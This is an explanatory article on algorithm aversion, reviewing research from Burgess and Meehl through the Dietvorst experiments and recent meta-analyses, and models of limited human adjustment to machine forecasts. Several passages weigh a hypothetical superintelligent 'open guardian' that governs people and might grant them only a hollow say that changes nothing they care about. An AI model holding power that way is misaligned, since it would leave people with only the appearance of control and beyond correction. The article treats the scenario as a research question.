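# Algorithm aversion and the demand for control over better automated decisions

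## What algorithm aversion, retained control and an open guardian are

Algorithm aversion is choosing a human's judgement over an algorithm's even though the algorithm is more accurate. The term originally referred to making this choice after learning that the algorithm errs. In this literature, an "algorithm" is any fixed rule that turns data into a forecast or a decision, from a weighted sum of exam marks to a neural network. Researchers study the behaviour because it makes forecasts and decisions less accurate than they could be. A simple remedy is to let people change the algorithm's output a little, since those who refuse an algorithm will often accept it on that condition.

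Suppose an admissions officer at a business school has to forecast how well each applicant will do. The school's analysts have built a statistical model from the records of past students, and she has seen that its forecasts for a few hundred applicants were more accurate than hers. Then the model predicts that one applicant will finish near the top of his class, and he drops out in the first year. She goes back to reading the files and making the forecasts herself, even though she has made worse errors and none of them ever made her stop forecasting. *Algorithm Aversion*, the 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that named this behaviour, describes the same double standard in driving. A driver who leaves her usual route on a hunch and arrives twenty minutes late shrugs it off, but she might well stop trusting her satellite navigation if it made the same mistake.

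### From parole boards to a named bias

In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board to run one of the first contests between experts and a formula (Recht, 2025, *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*). Burgess listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as his age, his offence and whether he had ever held a job, scored each fact 0 or 1, and added up the scores. Only one of 68 men with 16 or more favourable marks offended again, compared with 19 of 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess then used the records of 1,000 men to compare his method with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. With the cutoff at ten favourable marks, his predictions were correct for 86 percent of the men he expected to keep parole and 51 percent of those he expected to break it. The psychiatrists were correct for 85 and 80 percent of the first group, and 30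 and 51 percent of the second. They could also answer "uncertain", which Burgess's rule did not allow.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist trained at Minnesota, asked whether experts or formulas forecast better when given the same data and a short list of possible outcomes. He took up the question in lectures in 1947 and then in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In "clinical" prediction, an expert weighs the information in her head, while "statistical" prediction applies a formula based on past frequencies. Meehl reviewed 20 studies and found the formula seldom worse and often much better. Later reviews found similar results. In 2000, Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons. The formula won by roughly five percentage points or more in 46 percent of them, and the expert won clearly in fewer than 6 percent. In 2006, Ægisdóttir and colleagues counted 48 comparisons, of which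 52 percent favoured the formula, 38 percent came out level and 10 percent favoured the clinician. These results suggest that experts rarely beat formulas, but "algorithms beat experts" slightly overstates the evidence, since nearly half of Grove's comparisons were close to ties.

Some people doubted that the contest made sense. The psychologist Gordon Allport had objected in 1942 that even if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent does not necessarily have an 80 percent chance of reoffending, because his own life determines what he will do. Ten years later the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill gave the standard reply that if every patient is unique, a doctor's experience of earlier patients is worthless too. Meehl conceded more to the experts. Suppose a table gives Professor Glotz a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but the clinician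 knows that he has just broken his leg. She is right to overrule the table, and exceptions like this are still the best reason to let a person correct a machine. But Meehl also wrote that "always the actuary will have the final word," in the sense that someone should count how often clinicians are right when they claim to have spotted one of these exceptions, and ignore them if the table still does better.

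Recht argues that Meehl's result nearly follows from the rules of the contest. Let *x* be a person's record and *q_x* the share of people with that record to whom the event happens. If a judge scores forecasters by their average over many cases, the best forecast for anyone with record *x* depends only on *q_x* and the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), the best forecast is *q_x* itself. A formula that estimates *q_x* well from past cases is therefore very hard to beat without information from outside the record.

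By the same argument, a formula can be called "better" only if the outcomes fit on a short list, a machine can read the data, the future resembles the past, and people agree that the average is what counts. Formulas also become outdated. Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades although they lose their value within years. Meehl himself thought expert judgement indispensable for open-ended questions. Recht also points out that her own case matters more than the average to the person a decision concerns. Someone who rejects a formula because its score leaves out what she values is not making the admissions officer's mistake.

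Meehl's book caused lasting anger among clinicians. For decades, writers explained the resistance mostly from anecdote, saying that people want perfect forecasts, find formulas dehumanising, or think that a formula cannot learn. Dietvorst and colleagues named the resistance "algorithm aversion" and tested one explanation by letting people see a better model make mistakes before they chose whether to bet on it.

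The term then spread and its meaning loosened. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, separate the strict sense, in which the algorithm generally outperforms people, from "softer" ones in which nobody has clear evidence about which is more accurate. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) describes the aversion as "not strictly tied to performance differences". *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested the American public and a sample from the military academy at West Point on an aircraft-identification task, and coded any rejection of correct advice as algorithm aversion. But a person who has no way of knowing that advice is correct can have sound reasons to reject it. The strict sense is the one worth keeping because only it identifies behaviour that is plainly an error by the person's own aims. The opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation,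 is giving more weight to advice because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person.

### Retained control

Retained control is any right a person keeps to change, veto or steer a decision that a machine would otherwise make alone. A school that wants its admissions officer to keep using the model could leave her some of this control. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, distinguish outcome control from process control. Outcome control is the right to change the machine's output, such as by raising a forecast, lowering it or appealing against it. Process control is the right to influence how the machine reaches its output, for instance by choosing its inputs or its method. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes software that gives forecasters process control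 by letting them pick the statistical model and set its parameters.

The distinction between process control and decision control comes from research on fair procedures. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, trace it to Thibaut and Walker, who in 1975 defined process control as how far people may present evidence before a decision, and decision control as whether they have any say in the decision itself. This older sense of process control is weaker than the newer one, because a litigant who speaks before a judge has it even if the judge disregards every word.

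Outcome control has a simple model:

outcome = *m* + *a*, where −*k* ≤ *a* ≤ *k*

Here *m* is the machine's output, *a* is the person's adjustment, and *k* is the largest adjustment the rules allow. Suppose the model puts an applicant at the 62nd percentile of his future class and *k* is 5. The officer can enter any figure from 57 to 67. If she believes he belongs at 80, she can only enter 67. If *k* is zero, she cannot change the machine's output, and if *k* is very large, that output is only advice. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports an experiment in which *k* was 10, 5, 2 or 0 percentiles. Process control changes *m* rather than *a*. For example, if an officer gets the analysts to drop interview marks from the model, *m* changes for many applicants at once.

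The limit caps the damage that a bad adjustment can do. If the true value is *y*, the error after adjustment, |*y* − (*m* + *a*)|, exceeds the machine's own error, |*y* − *m*|, by at most *k*. Adjustments lower the average squared error only if twice the average of *a*(*y* − *m*) is greater than the average of *a*². The officer therefore has to move forecasts in the direction of the machine's errors often enough to outweigh the times she moves them the wrong way. To do that, she needs to know something that the model does not contain, such as a broken leg. But a small *k*, which limits the harm she can do, also makes retained control nearly useless in this case, the one that best justifies it. If the table puts Professor Glotz at 90 percent and *k* is 5, the clinician who has seen the plaster cast can lower the forecast only to 85.

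The control a person has is *k*. The control she uses is the average size of *a*, ignoring its sign. The control she feels is the rating she gives when a researcher asks how much in charge she was. An officer with a *k* of 10 who never changes a forecast uses no control, but she may still feel in charge because she could have changed it. Another officer with a *k* of 2 may use all of it every time and still feel that she has little say. *A guide to constructs of control* (Skinner, 1996) applied a similar division to more than 100 terms from psychology, separating objective control, subjective control and experiences of control. Much confusion about whether people "want control" comes from failing to distinguish between having control, using it and feeling it.

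The sense of agency is the experience of causing events through one's own actions. It can differ from the control a person has, since she can feel that she brought about something that would have happened anyway. Psychologists can ask people to rate this feeling, but a direct question may prompt the answer that the researcher seems to expect. They therefore also use an indirect measure, intentional binding, which is the perceived shortening of the interval between an action and its effect, as when someone presses a key, hears a tone a moment later and judges the gap to be shorter than it was.

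### Effective, nominal and hollow control

Effective control is the range of outcomes that a person's choice can bring about. In the model above, this range is the interval from *m* − *k* to *m* + *k*. A driver who can leave the navigation system's route at any junction has a lot of effective control.

Nominal control is a formal right to intervene that can change the outcome little or not at all. For example, a scheduling program might put a warehouse worker on the night shift but let him move his start by up to fifteen minutes. That small change may still save his job if his last bus arrives five minutes after the shift begins.

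Hollow control is control in name only, because everything its holder cares about stays as the machine would have set it. The same fifteen minutes would be worth nothing to a colleague who wants to be at home with her children at night.

The size of *k* alone therefore does not determine whether control is hollow. If *k* is 5 and the officer cares only about whether the applicant at the 62nd percentile gets in, the answer depends on the school's cutoff. If the school admits everyone above 65, her adjustment can decide the outcome. If the cutoff is 70, he is rejected whatever permitted figure she enters. Control is hollow when everything its holder cares about comes out the same for every permitted value of *a*. Checking this requires knowing what the holder cares about as well as what the rules allow.

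Psychologists have created the simplest case of nominal control in the laboratory. Langlois, Cramer and Mohagen (2002), in *Isolating the Effects of Control, Choice, and Prediction*, told participants that they would work on a task for a short or a long time, depending on which envelope the participant or the experimenter picked. The envelopes held different times in some conditions and the same time in others. A participant who picks between identical envelopes has a choice but no control. Cramer, Nickels and DeBlock (2023), in *Perceived Control in Multiple Option Scenarios*, varied the number of options from two to five, again either the same or different. They measure actual control by whether the choice makes a difference, so adding more identical options does not increase it.

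### The open guardian

An open guardian is a hypothetical superintelligent AI that protects or governs people and lets them know it. Writers on the future of AI have proposed several kinds of guardian. Openness matters because people cannot refuse a guardian they do not know about. Under an open guardian, people would know that a better judge than themselves was making or guiding the decisions that shape their lives, much as the admissions officer knows that her model outperforms her. Her position is easier because the model is only modestly better than she is and she can stop using it, while a guardian would be vastly better than people and they might have no way to dismiss it.

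Nobody knows how a margin of that size affects aversion. Dietvorst and colleagues left open whether people would still turn away from an algorithm many times more accurate than they are. They presumed that a large enough advantage would win people back, but they didn't think the question was very urgent, because real algorithms rarely had such a lead. The question is urgent for a guardian, and the answer depends on why people refuse. Sunstein and Gaffe list several causes, including a harsher reaction to an algorithm's errors than to a person's, and a desire for agency. If people refuse because of errors, they would seldom refuse a guardian that almost never errs. If they refuse because they want agency, greater accuracy would not help, and might leave them with even less to decide.

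Would a small retained say lead people to accept life under an open guardian, rather than put up with it because they cannot leave? And would that say be hollow? Both could be true. A guardian could safely grant a small *k* because a small *k* changes little, and if people's contentment follows the control they feel more closely than the control they have, they might be content with a say that alters nothing they care about. No experiment has tested such a guardian. The evidence comes from people dealing with forecasting models, laboratory buttons and workplace software, most of it only modestly better than they are, so any conclusion about the guardian is an inference.

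## Experiments in which people drop a better model after seeing it err

The evidence for algorithm aversion in the strict sense begins with five experiments that Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015. In each, people forecast real outcomes and then bet money on either a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. The researchers varied what people saw before betting.

In the first experiment, 361 people at the Wharton School's laboratory played the role of admissions officers. They read the files of real business students, which included test scores, interview marks and work experience, and forecast how each student had ranked among their classmates. The ranking combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer, and promotions and raises two years later. Participants knew that analysts had used the same information about hundreds of past students to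 build a model.

The researchers randomly split these people into four groups. One group watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned the student's true percentile after each one. Another made 15 forecasts of their own, with the same feedback. A third did both, so they saw their own forecast, the model's and the true percentile together. The control group skipped this stage. Everyone then made a single choice about whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar.

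The other experiments changed one or two things at a time. The second showed everyone both records and varied the payment rule. Studies 3a and 3b were run online with a different task. People ranked American states from 1 to 50 by the number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as the state's population rank and its number of major airports. After ten practice rounds, they made a single paid forecast, worth a dollar if it was exactly right and 15 cents less for every rank of error. In Study 4, each participant saw exactly what one person in the first experiment had seen, then bet on either that person or the model.

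| Study | Task | Participants | Rival to the model | Model's average error | Human's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Business students | 361 | Oneself | 22.1 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles |
| 2 | Business students | 206 | Oneself | 22.6 percentiles | 28.6 percentiles |
| 3a | Airline passengers | 410 | Oneself | 4.5 ranks | 8.9 ranks |
| 3b | Airline passengers | 1,036 | Oneself | 4.3 ranks | 8.3 ranks |
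| 4 | Business students | 354 | Another person | 22.0 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles |

Including the practice rounds, people's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in the student task and 90 to 97 percent larger in the airline task. Participants in every group of every experiment would have done better to bet on the model.

Across the five experiments, 741 people saw how both the model and the human had performed, and 610 of them (83 percent) saw the model beat the human. They were still among the least likely to bet on the model. In all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had watched the model perform chose it less often than those who had not. Watching the human perform had no comparable effect on bets on the human, although the human made larger errors. When the researchers kept only the people who had seen the model win, the effect remained in three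 of the four experiments but was no longer statistically significant in the smaller airline sample (p = 0.11).

Dietvorst and colleagues disclose in a footnote that some similar studies, run before Study 3a, had given weaker results. They therefore repeated 3a, the smaller airline study, with about two and a half times as many people and found a clear effect. The effect is probably not due to chance, though it seems to be weaker in some settings than in others.

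Vanity cannot be the whole explanation, because people in Study 4 also dropped the model in favour of a stranger. But they bet on the model more often than people in Study 1, who chose between the model and themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger among those whom the algorithm threatens to replace, but they warn that this suggestion rests on a comparison of two separate experiments.

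### Why errors put people off

Dietvorst and colleagues think that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Participants' ratings in the first experiment fit this. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's performance. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own performance, a difference small enough to be chance. Seeing the model err lowered confidence in it in all four experiments, while seeing the human err lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4.

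Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable. In the first experiment, the control group guessed that 47 percent of the model's forecasts would fall within five percentiles of the truth, while people who had watched it guessed 28 percent. Judging from the payouts, the real figure was about 18 percent, so those who had watched the model were closer to the truth but still too generous. Their mistake was to rate the model only about level with the human, and most of them then bet on the human. In general, people chose the model only when they had more confidence in it than in the human, and chose the human when they had equal confidence in both.

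The double standard also looks less complete in the airline data than the ratings suggest. People in Study 3b who had seen nothing expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to get 17. The model actually got 6 right, and people got 2. Those who had watched the model expected about 15 from it and about 9 from themselves, roughly half what the first group expected in each case. The double standard shows up in people's confidence and bets, but much less in these estimates.

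The airline data count against an older explanation, that people want perfect forecasts and think only a human can deliver one. Someone who thought this could accept that the model is better on average and still bet on herself, hoping to get the forecast exactly right. But every group in Study 3b thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Even among the people who believed this, 55 percent of those who had seen the model err bet on it, compared with 63 percent of those who had not.

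People may also treat a human's errors as temporary. Participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and at improving with practice. Such improvement would justify forgiving a human, but the first experiment showed little sign of it. The forecasts of people who saw both records were off by an average of 26.7 percentiles during practice, and those of the whole sample were off by 26.6 in the paid round.

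In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) later proposed an explanation that doesn't depend on people disliking machines. Across nine studies with 4,820 people, they found that each further unit of error bothers people less than the one before. A forecast that is 5 points off feels much worse than a perfect one, but one that is 45 points off feels hardly worse than one that is 40 off. Someone who feels this way will take a chance on a forecaster who is sometimes very good and sometimes terrible.

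Suppose the displeasure an error causes is the square root of its size. A model that is always 16 points off causes a displeasure of 4 each time. A human who is 1 point off half the time and 36 points off the other half causes a displeasure of 1 or 6, which averages 3.5. The human's average error is 18.5 points, about 16 percent more than the model's, but the human feels like the better forecaster. If the outcome is easier to predict and the model is always just 1 point off, the displeasure it causes drops to 1, and the same human looks much worse. On this account, people should turn away from good algorithms mainly where nobody can forecast well, and Dietvorst and Bharti report this pattern.

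This account explains why people might prefer a human in the student task, where even the model's forecasts were usually far off. It fits the airline task less well, because people there already thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. On a nine-point scale, people in Study 3b who had seen no forecasts rated the model's chance of a perfect forecast 1.8 points above their own. Among those who had watched the model, the gap was 1.1 or 1.2 points. The account can still explain part of the result, since seeing the model err made the gamble on their own forecasts look less bad, though still worse than relying on the model.

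People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on the standard they hold it to. In an experiment described by Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works, participants learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal. They kept their own forecasts even though they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst interprets this as people treating human judgement as the default and asking whether the algorithm is good enough, when they should ask whether it is better. That fits the ties in the 2015 data. It also means that a high goal can turn people against the algorithm without turning them against human judgement, even if neither can reach the goal.

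### Before anyone has seen an error

In the 2015 paper, participants who had seen no forecasts either preferred the model or were indifferent, as Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation*. The paper therefore does not show that people distrust algorithms in general, though many writers cite it as proof that they do. Logg, Minson and Moore's own experiments test people who have seen no forecasts.

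They measured how far people move towards advice. A participant makes an estimate, receives advice and may then revise:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and could revise their guesses after receiving the advice "163 pounds", which was one pound off. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved an average of 45 percent of the way toward it, compared with 30 percent for people who thought it came from other participants. Both groups received the same advice, so only the label can explain the difference. Logg and colleagues found similar gaps when people forecast the chart positions of songs and guessed how attractive one stranger would find another. They also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers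 expected the opposite.

Another of their experiments reused the airline task without any feedback. When choosing between the model and another participant, 88 percent of people bet on the model, compared with 66 percent when choosing between the model and themselves. People were about equally confident in the model in both cases, but they trusted themselves more than they trusted a stranger. Some of what looks like aversion to algorithms is therefore people's high opinion of themselves, which would also lead them to ignore a human adviser.

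Logg and colleagues compared 70 American national security professionals, who had experience in forecasting, with 301 members of the public on a set of estimates and forecasts. The public gave more weight to algorithmic advice than to human advice. The professionals gave little weight to either, and they were less accurate than the public when the advice came from an algorithm.

People who show "appreciation" for an algorithm can still give it too little weight. In a further experiment, people gave 24 percent weight to the estimate of one random person and 34 percent to an algorithm that drew on the estimates of 314 people. Logg and colleagues argue that the right weights would have been about 50 and 100 percent. By that standard, people underweighted the person by about 26 percentage points and the algorithm by about 66.

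### Tasks that seem to need a human

Trust in an algorithm also depends on the task. Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019) found in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* that consumers trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. They add in a summary for practitioners, *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), that consumers expect algorithms to do badly at things humans approach with intuition or emotion. Making a task look more objective raised people's trust in the algorithm, so the aversion depends partly on how the task is described.

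The attraction experiment of Logg and colleagues need not contradict this, even though romantic attraction is highly subjective. Their participants were predicting a rating from 1 to 100, which has a right answer, and the alternative to the algorithm was a group of strangers. Someone choosing a partner for herself has much better grounds than the participants did for thinking that she knows something the algorithm does not.

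People resist AI more when a decision is moral. In *From Tools to Agents*, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) pooled 287 results from experiments that compared how people accept an AI and a human in the same role. They measured each difference as *d*, the average response to the AI minus the average response to the human, divided by the spread of responses. With other features held constant, *d* was 0.20 lower for tasks that involve moral judgement and 0.23 lower for tasks that involve private information. It was 0.34 lower when the AI acted by itself than when it only advised. Li and colleagues consider the moral result consistent with Bigman and Gray's *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018). They also cite Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), who argue that people object to algorithms making moral trade-offs because they expect an algorithm to consider only the consequences.

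Most of these moral cases are not algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because nobody can check a criminal sentence or a triage decision against an agreed right answer the way an admissions officer can check a forecast against what the student later did.

### Forty rounds with a running score

In the 2015 experiments, participants saw 10 or 15 practice forecasts and then made one choice. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, had people choose repeatedly. In each of 40 rounds, 143 students in Wolfsburg predicted whether a share price would rise or fall, or left the prediction to an algorithm. They knew that the algorithm was right 70 percent of the time. Guessing was right about half the time. Each correct prediction earned 50 cents, so a student could expect €14 from always delegating and €10 from always guessing.

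In the first five rounds, students delegated only 25 percent of their predictions. So they mostly refused the algorithm before they had seen it fail, when they had only been told how often it would. After every round, the software showed what the price had done, what the student had earned, and what she would have earned by always delegating. In the last five rounds, students delegated 51 percent of their predictions. Almost all of the increase came in the first 20 rounds.

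Feedback therefore pushed people towards the algorithm here and away from it in 2015. The running score may be the reason, since it showed each student the cost of her guesses in euros and she could change her mind in the next round. But Filiz and colleagues had no comparison group that played 40 rounds without the score, so practice alone may explain part of the shift. Half of the predictions at the end were still guesses, even though the students knew the odds and had seen the running score. Perhaps some of them liked guessing enough to give up a few cents a round.

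### Pooled results

By 2025 there were enough experiments for several large meta-analyses, and their results disagree less than their headline findings suggest. Li and colleagues analysed 287 results covering more than 119,000 people and found an average *d* of −0.15. This means that if one random person responds to an AI and another to a human, the first has about a 46 percent chance of giving the more favourable response, compared with 50 percent if there were no aversion. The aversion has been shrinking by about 0.02 in *d* a year.

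A second analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covers 440 results from 76,142 people and reports an average effect of −0.21, with values near zero in the most recent years. The effect was smaller in more realistic studies, so some of the measured aversion may come from artificial laboratory scenarios.

Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, think that a single average hides two opposite effects. Across 442 results, people preferred the AI (*d* = 0.27) when they saw it as more capable than humans at the task and didn't think the task called for attention to the individual. Otherwise they preferred the human (*d* = −0.50).

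On average, people were averse to AI even when it seemed more capable, if they wanted individual treatment. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* puts the figure for these cases at −0.43 with outliers removed, from only 14 samples. Individual results also vary widely. Even in the group most favourable to AI, the researchers expect 80 percent of new results to fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so a new experiment of that kind could easily find mild aversion.

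Qin and colleagues also found stronger appreciation in countries with low unemployment. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people who worry about being replaced are less likely to embrace AI. This is consistent with the tentative evidence from Study 4, but a correlation between countries is weak support. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for robots than for disembodied algorithms, whereas *Not all AI is created equal* found that robots got the worst reception of all. The two teams selected and sorted their studies differently, and neither result looks reliable.

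These averages have two further limitations. Most of the pooled experiments measure whether people like or accept an AI, often without showing them how well it performs. That is mainly the softer aversion that Sunstein and Gaffe describe, and a decline in it need not mean that people have become more forgiving of errors they see. The studies are also older than the publication dates suggest. The newest article that Qin and colleagues analysed is from 2022, so their results are almost no evidence about people who use chatbots every day. Li and colleagues include some more recent work and find that people accept general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT more readily than specialised ones, by 0.28, but only 37 of their 287 results involve such systems.

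### A decision-maker that seldom errs

None of these experiments tested a machine that is almost always right. In the first experiment, people who watched 15 forecasts saw the model miss about 12 times by the standard that determined their pay. If an open guardian made one serious mistake in every 10,000 decisions, someone who watched 15 decisions would almost certainly see no mistake. They would then be in the same position as Logg's participants, who mostly favoured the algorithm.

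But people could also learn from the news about mistakes they hadn't seen themselves. If the guardian made one decision a day for each of ten million people, the same error rate would produce 1,000 serious mistakes a day, any of which could be reported. If humans had stopped making those decisions, people would also have no human record to compare with these mistakes. This is an inference from arithmetic, not an experimental result, but it suggests that even very high accuracy would not be enough to prevent aversion to the guardian.

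The explanations lead to different predictions. If diminishing sensitivity is the main cause, people should accept a guardian that is nearly always right, because no human could beat it by gambling. If people punish machines for each error they notice, how widely errors are publicized could matter more than how often they happen. High expectations could make the reaction to errors worse. In 2012 journalists celebrated the forecaster Nate Silver's model after it correctly predicted the result in all 50 states in the American presidential election. Dietvorst and colleagues doubted that this enthusiasm would extend to algorithms that turn out to be imperfect. A meta-analysis by Li and colleagues gives some support to that doubt. They found that people accept an AI more when they see it as more capable than humans, but they found no detectable effect of describing its results as reliable.

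The experiments are least informative about what people do when they cannot stop using an algorithm. Every participant in the 2015 experiments could switch to a human forecaster, and the researchers measured aversion by counting those who did. People under an automated guardian might lose confidence in it in the same way but be unable to dismiss it. Letting them modify its decisions may be a milder remedy than letting them leave, since Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people who could modify an algorithm's forecasts were more tolerant of its errors.

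## Experiments in which people may adjust the model's forecasts

People who drop a model because they cannot forgive its errors might keep it if they could try to correct them. Dietvorst and colleagues tested this idea in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. In its three main experiments, participants used nine facts about each high school senior to forecast the student's percentile on a standardised maths test. A statistical model built on the records of thousands of students used the same facts. All participants read that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the first two experiments, they did not see the model make errors before choosing whether to use it, as many participants in the 2015 experiments had.

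### Ten percentiles, five or two

Study 1 took place in a university laboratory with 288 people, who each made forecasts for 20 students. Most of them first chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus. Of those who could not change the model's forecasts, 32 percent chose the model. The share was 76 percent among people who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 percent among people who could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount. People who could adjust the model had smaller errors and larger bonuses because more of them used it, not because they were better forecasters themselves.

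The remaining participants did not have this choice. They saw the model's forecast for each student and then entered any figure they liked. Their forecasts differed from the model's by 8.18 percentiles on average, compared with 18.66 for people who had not seen them. No one who saw the model's forecasts had an average error above 28 percentiles. Seeing a forecast first seems to pull people's own estimates towards it, even when they are free to ignore it.

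The 32 percent figure is weaker evidence of aversion in the strict sense than the 2015 results. Participants knew the model's average error but had no record of their own accuracy to compare it with, so someone who expected to be off by only 15 percentiles had a reason to decline the model. That expectation would probably have been too optimistic, since people in Study 3 who chose to rely on their own forecasts were off by 24.5 percentiles on average.

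In Study 2, the researchers varied the limit *k* to find out how much control people need. The 816 participants did the same task online.

| Largest change allowed | Chose the model | Average change | Part of the limit used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 | 67% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 | 52% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 | 50% |

Almost as many people chose to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to 10, and the differences among the three limits were small enough to be due to chance. A supplementary experiment varied how many forecasts people could overrule, and this also made little difference. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome but care little about how much they have. They add that fewer people might have chosen the model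 with a limit of 1 percentile, and more might have chosen it with a limit of 20.

People with a limit of 10 percentiles moved forecasts by 5 on average. Those with a limit of 5 used about half of it, and those with a limit of 2 used about two thirds. This surprised the researchers, because the average change under the limit of 10 suggested that people with the smaller limits would use nearly all of them. Perhaps people judge what counts as a moderate change by the limit they have.

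People who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 2 percentiles had real control, since the figures they entered became the official forecasts, but that control was worth very little money. The bonus was 50 cents for an average error of up to 5 percentiles, and it fell by 10 cents for every further 5. The model's usual error of 17.5 earned 20 cents. Someone who moved every forecast 2 percentiles in the right direction would have cut the error to about 15.5 and still earned 20 cents. They would have earned more only if the model's error for their particular students was just above a bonus threshold. A limit of 10 was about as popular as a limit of 2, although moving every forecast 10 percentiles in the right direction would have cut the error to about 7.5 and doubled the bonus.

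In both earlier experiments, people chose before they had used the model. In Study 3, 818 people online first made ten forecasts using a randomly assigned method. Half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could change them freely. Participants then rated their satisfaction with the method, learned how far off they had been and what they had earned, and chose a method for ten more forecasts. They could pick the model alone, their own forecasts alone, or an adjustable model.

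People who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied than people who had to accept them, and those who could adjust them by at most 10 percentiles were as satisfied as those who could adjust them without limit. After seeing the errors, more than 80 percent of every group kept using the model in some way, and 51 to 74 percent, depending on the group, chose the adjustable version. In 2015, when people had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none, feedback had made them less likely to choose the model.

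People who had been allowed to adjust the model's forecasts were also more willing to give up that option. In the second round, 30 percent of them chose the model alone, compared with 12 percent of those who had started with a fixed model. They also had more confidence in the model relative to themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that satisfaction with the method may improve people's opinion of the model. But they note that the comparison is flawed, because people with the fixed model made no forecasts of their own in the first round and so got no feedback that might have lowered their opinion of themselves.

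### What a small say costs

Participants often made the model's forecasts worse. How much worse depends on how their changes relate to the model's errors. If *e* is the true value minus the model's forecast, an adjustment *a* leaves an error of *e* − *a*, so

average of (*e* − *a*)² = average of *e*² − 2 × average of *ae* + average of *a*²

If someone adjusts by hunches that carry no information about the errors, the middle term is zero and the mean squared error rises by the average of *a*². No adjustment can exceed *k*, so the rise is at most *k*².

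An average error of 17.5 percentiles implies a mean squared error of at least 17.5², or about 306. Adjustments of up to 2 percentiles can therefore raise it by at most 4/306, or about 1.3 percent, and adjustments of up to 10 by at most 100/306, or about 33 percent. People in Study 2 did not use the full limit, and the average of *a*² cannot exceed *k* times the average size of *a*, so their changes could raise the mean squared error by at most 0.9 percent with a limit of 2 and 16 percent with a limit of 10.

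The result is different if adjustments are informed, meaning they tend to move forecasts towards the truth, or perverse, meaning they tend to move them away from it. An officer's adjustment may be informed if he has heard that a student was ill on the day of the test, and perverse if he marks students down for a weakness that the model has already counted. The next table gives the change in mean squared error when the model is always off by exactly 17.5 and the person always uses the full allowance.

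| Limit | Always the right direction | Right half the time | Always the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −22% | +1.3% | +24% |
| 5 | −49% | +8% | +65% |
| 10 | −82% | +33% | +147% |

In this example, she breaks even if she picks the right direction in a share 1/2 + *k*/70 of cases, which is 53 percent with a limit of 2 and 64 percent with a limit of 10. So a person with slight knowledge can improve the model's forecasts with many small changes but make them worse with large ones.

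The first round of Study 3 is a fair test of how adjustments affect accuracy, because the researchers assigned the methods at random. People with an adjustment limit of 10 did about as well as the model alone, and people with no limit did significantly worse. In the second round, people chose their own method, which makes the comparison less reliable. The average error was 17.90 percentiles for those who chose a limit of 10, 18.20 for the model alone, 20.25 for free adjustment, and 24.50 for their own forecasts.

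When people cannot adjust a model, many refuse to use it, which also raises the average error. The shares from Study 2 and the errors from Study 3 can be combined into a rough estimate. With a fixed model, the 47 percent of people who use it are off by 18.2 percentiles and the 53 percent who refuse it by 24.5, for an average of 21.5. When people may adjust forecasts by up to 2 percentiles, 68 percent use the model, and the average falls to 20.2 if their changes do no harm. Even if they all moved every forecast 2 percentiles the wrong way, the average would be 21.6, almost the same as with the fixed model. With a limit of 10, moving every forecast the full 10 percentiles the wrong way would raise the average to about 27.

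The 1.3 percent figure depends on the model being mediocre. If a model is typically off by only 1 percentile, random changes of 2 percentiles multiply its mean squared error by five, although the result is still far better than people's own forecasts. A more accurate model also leaves less to correct, so more of the changes do harm. This suggests that an open guardian that almost never erred could give people a small say without much harm, but they would hardly ever improve its decisions unless they knew something it did not.

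### Repeats with bicycles, shares and human forecasts

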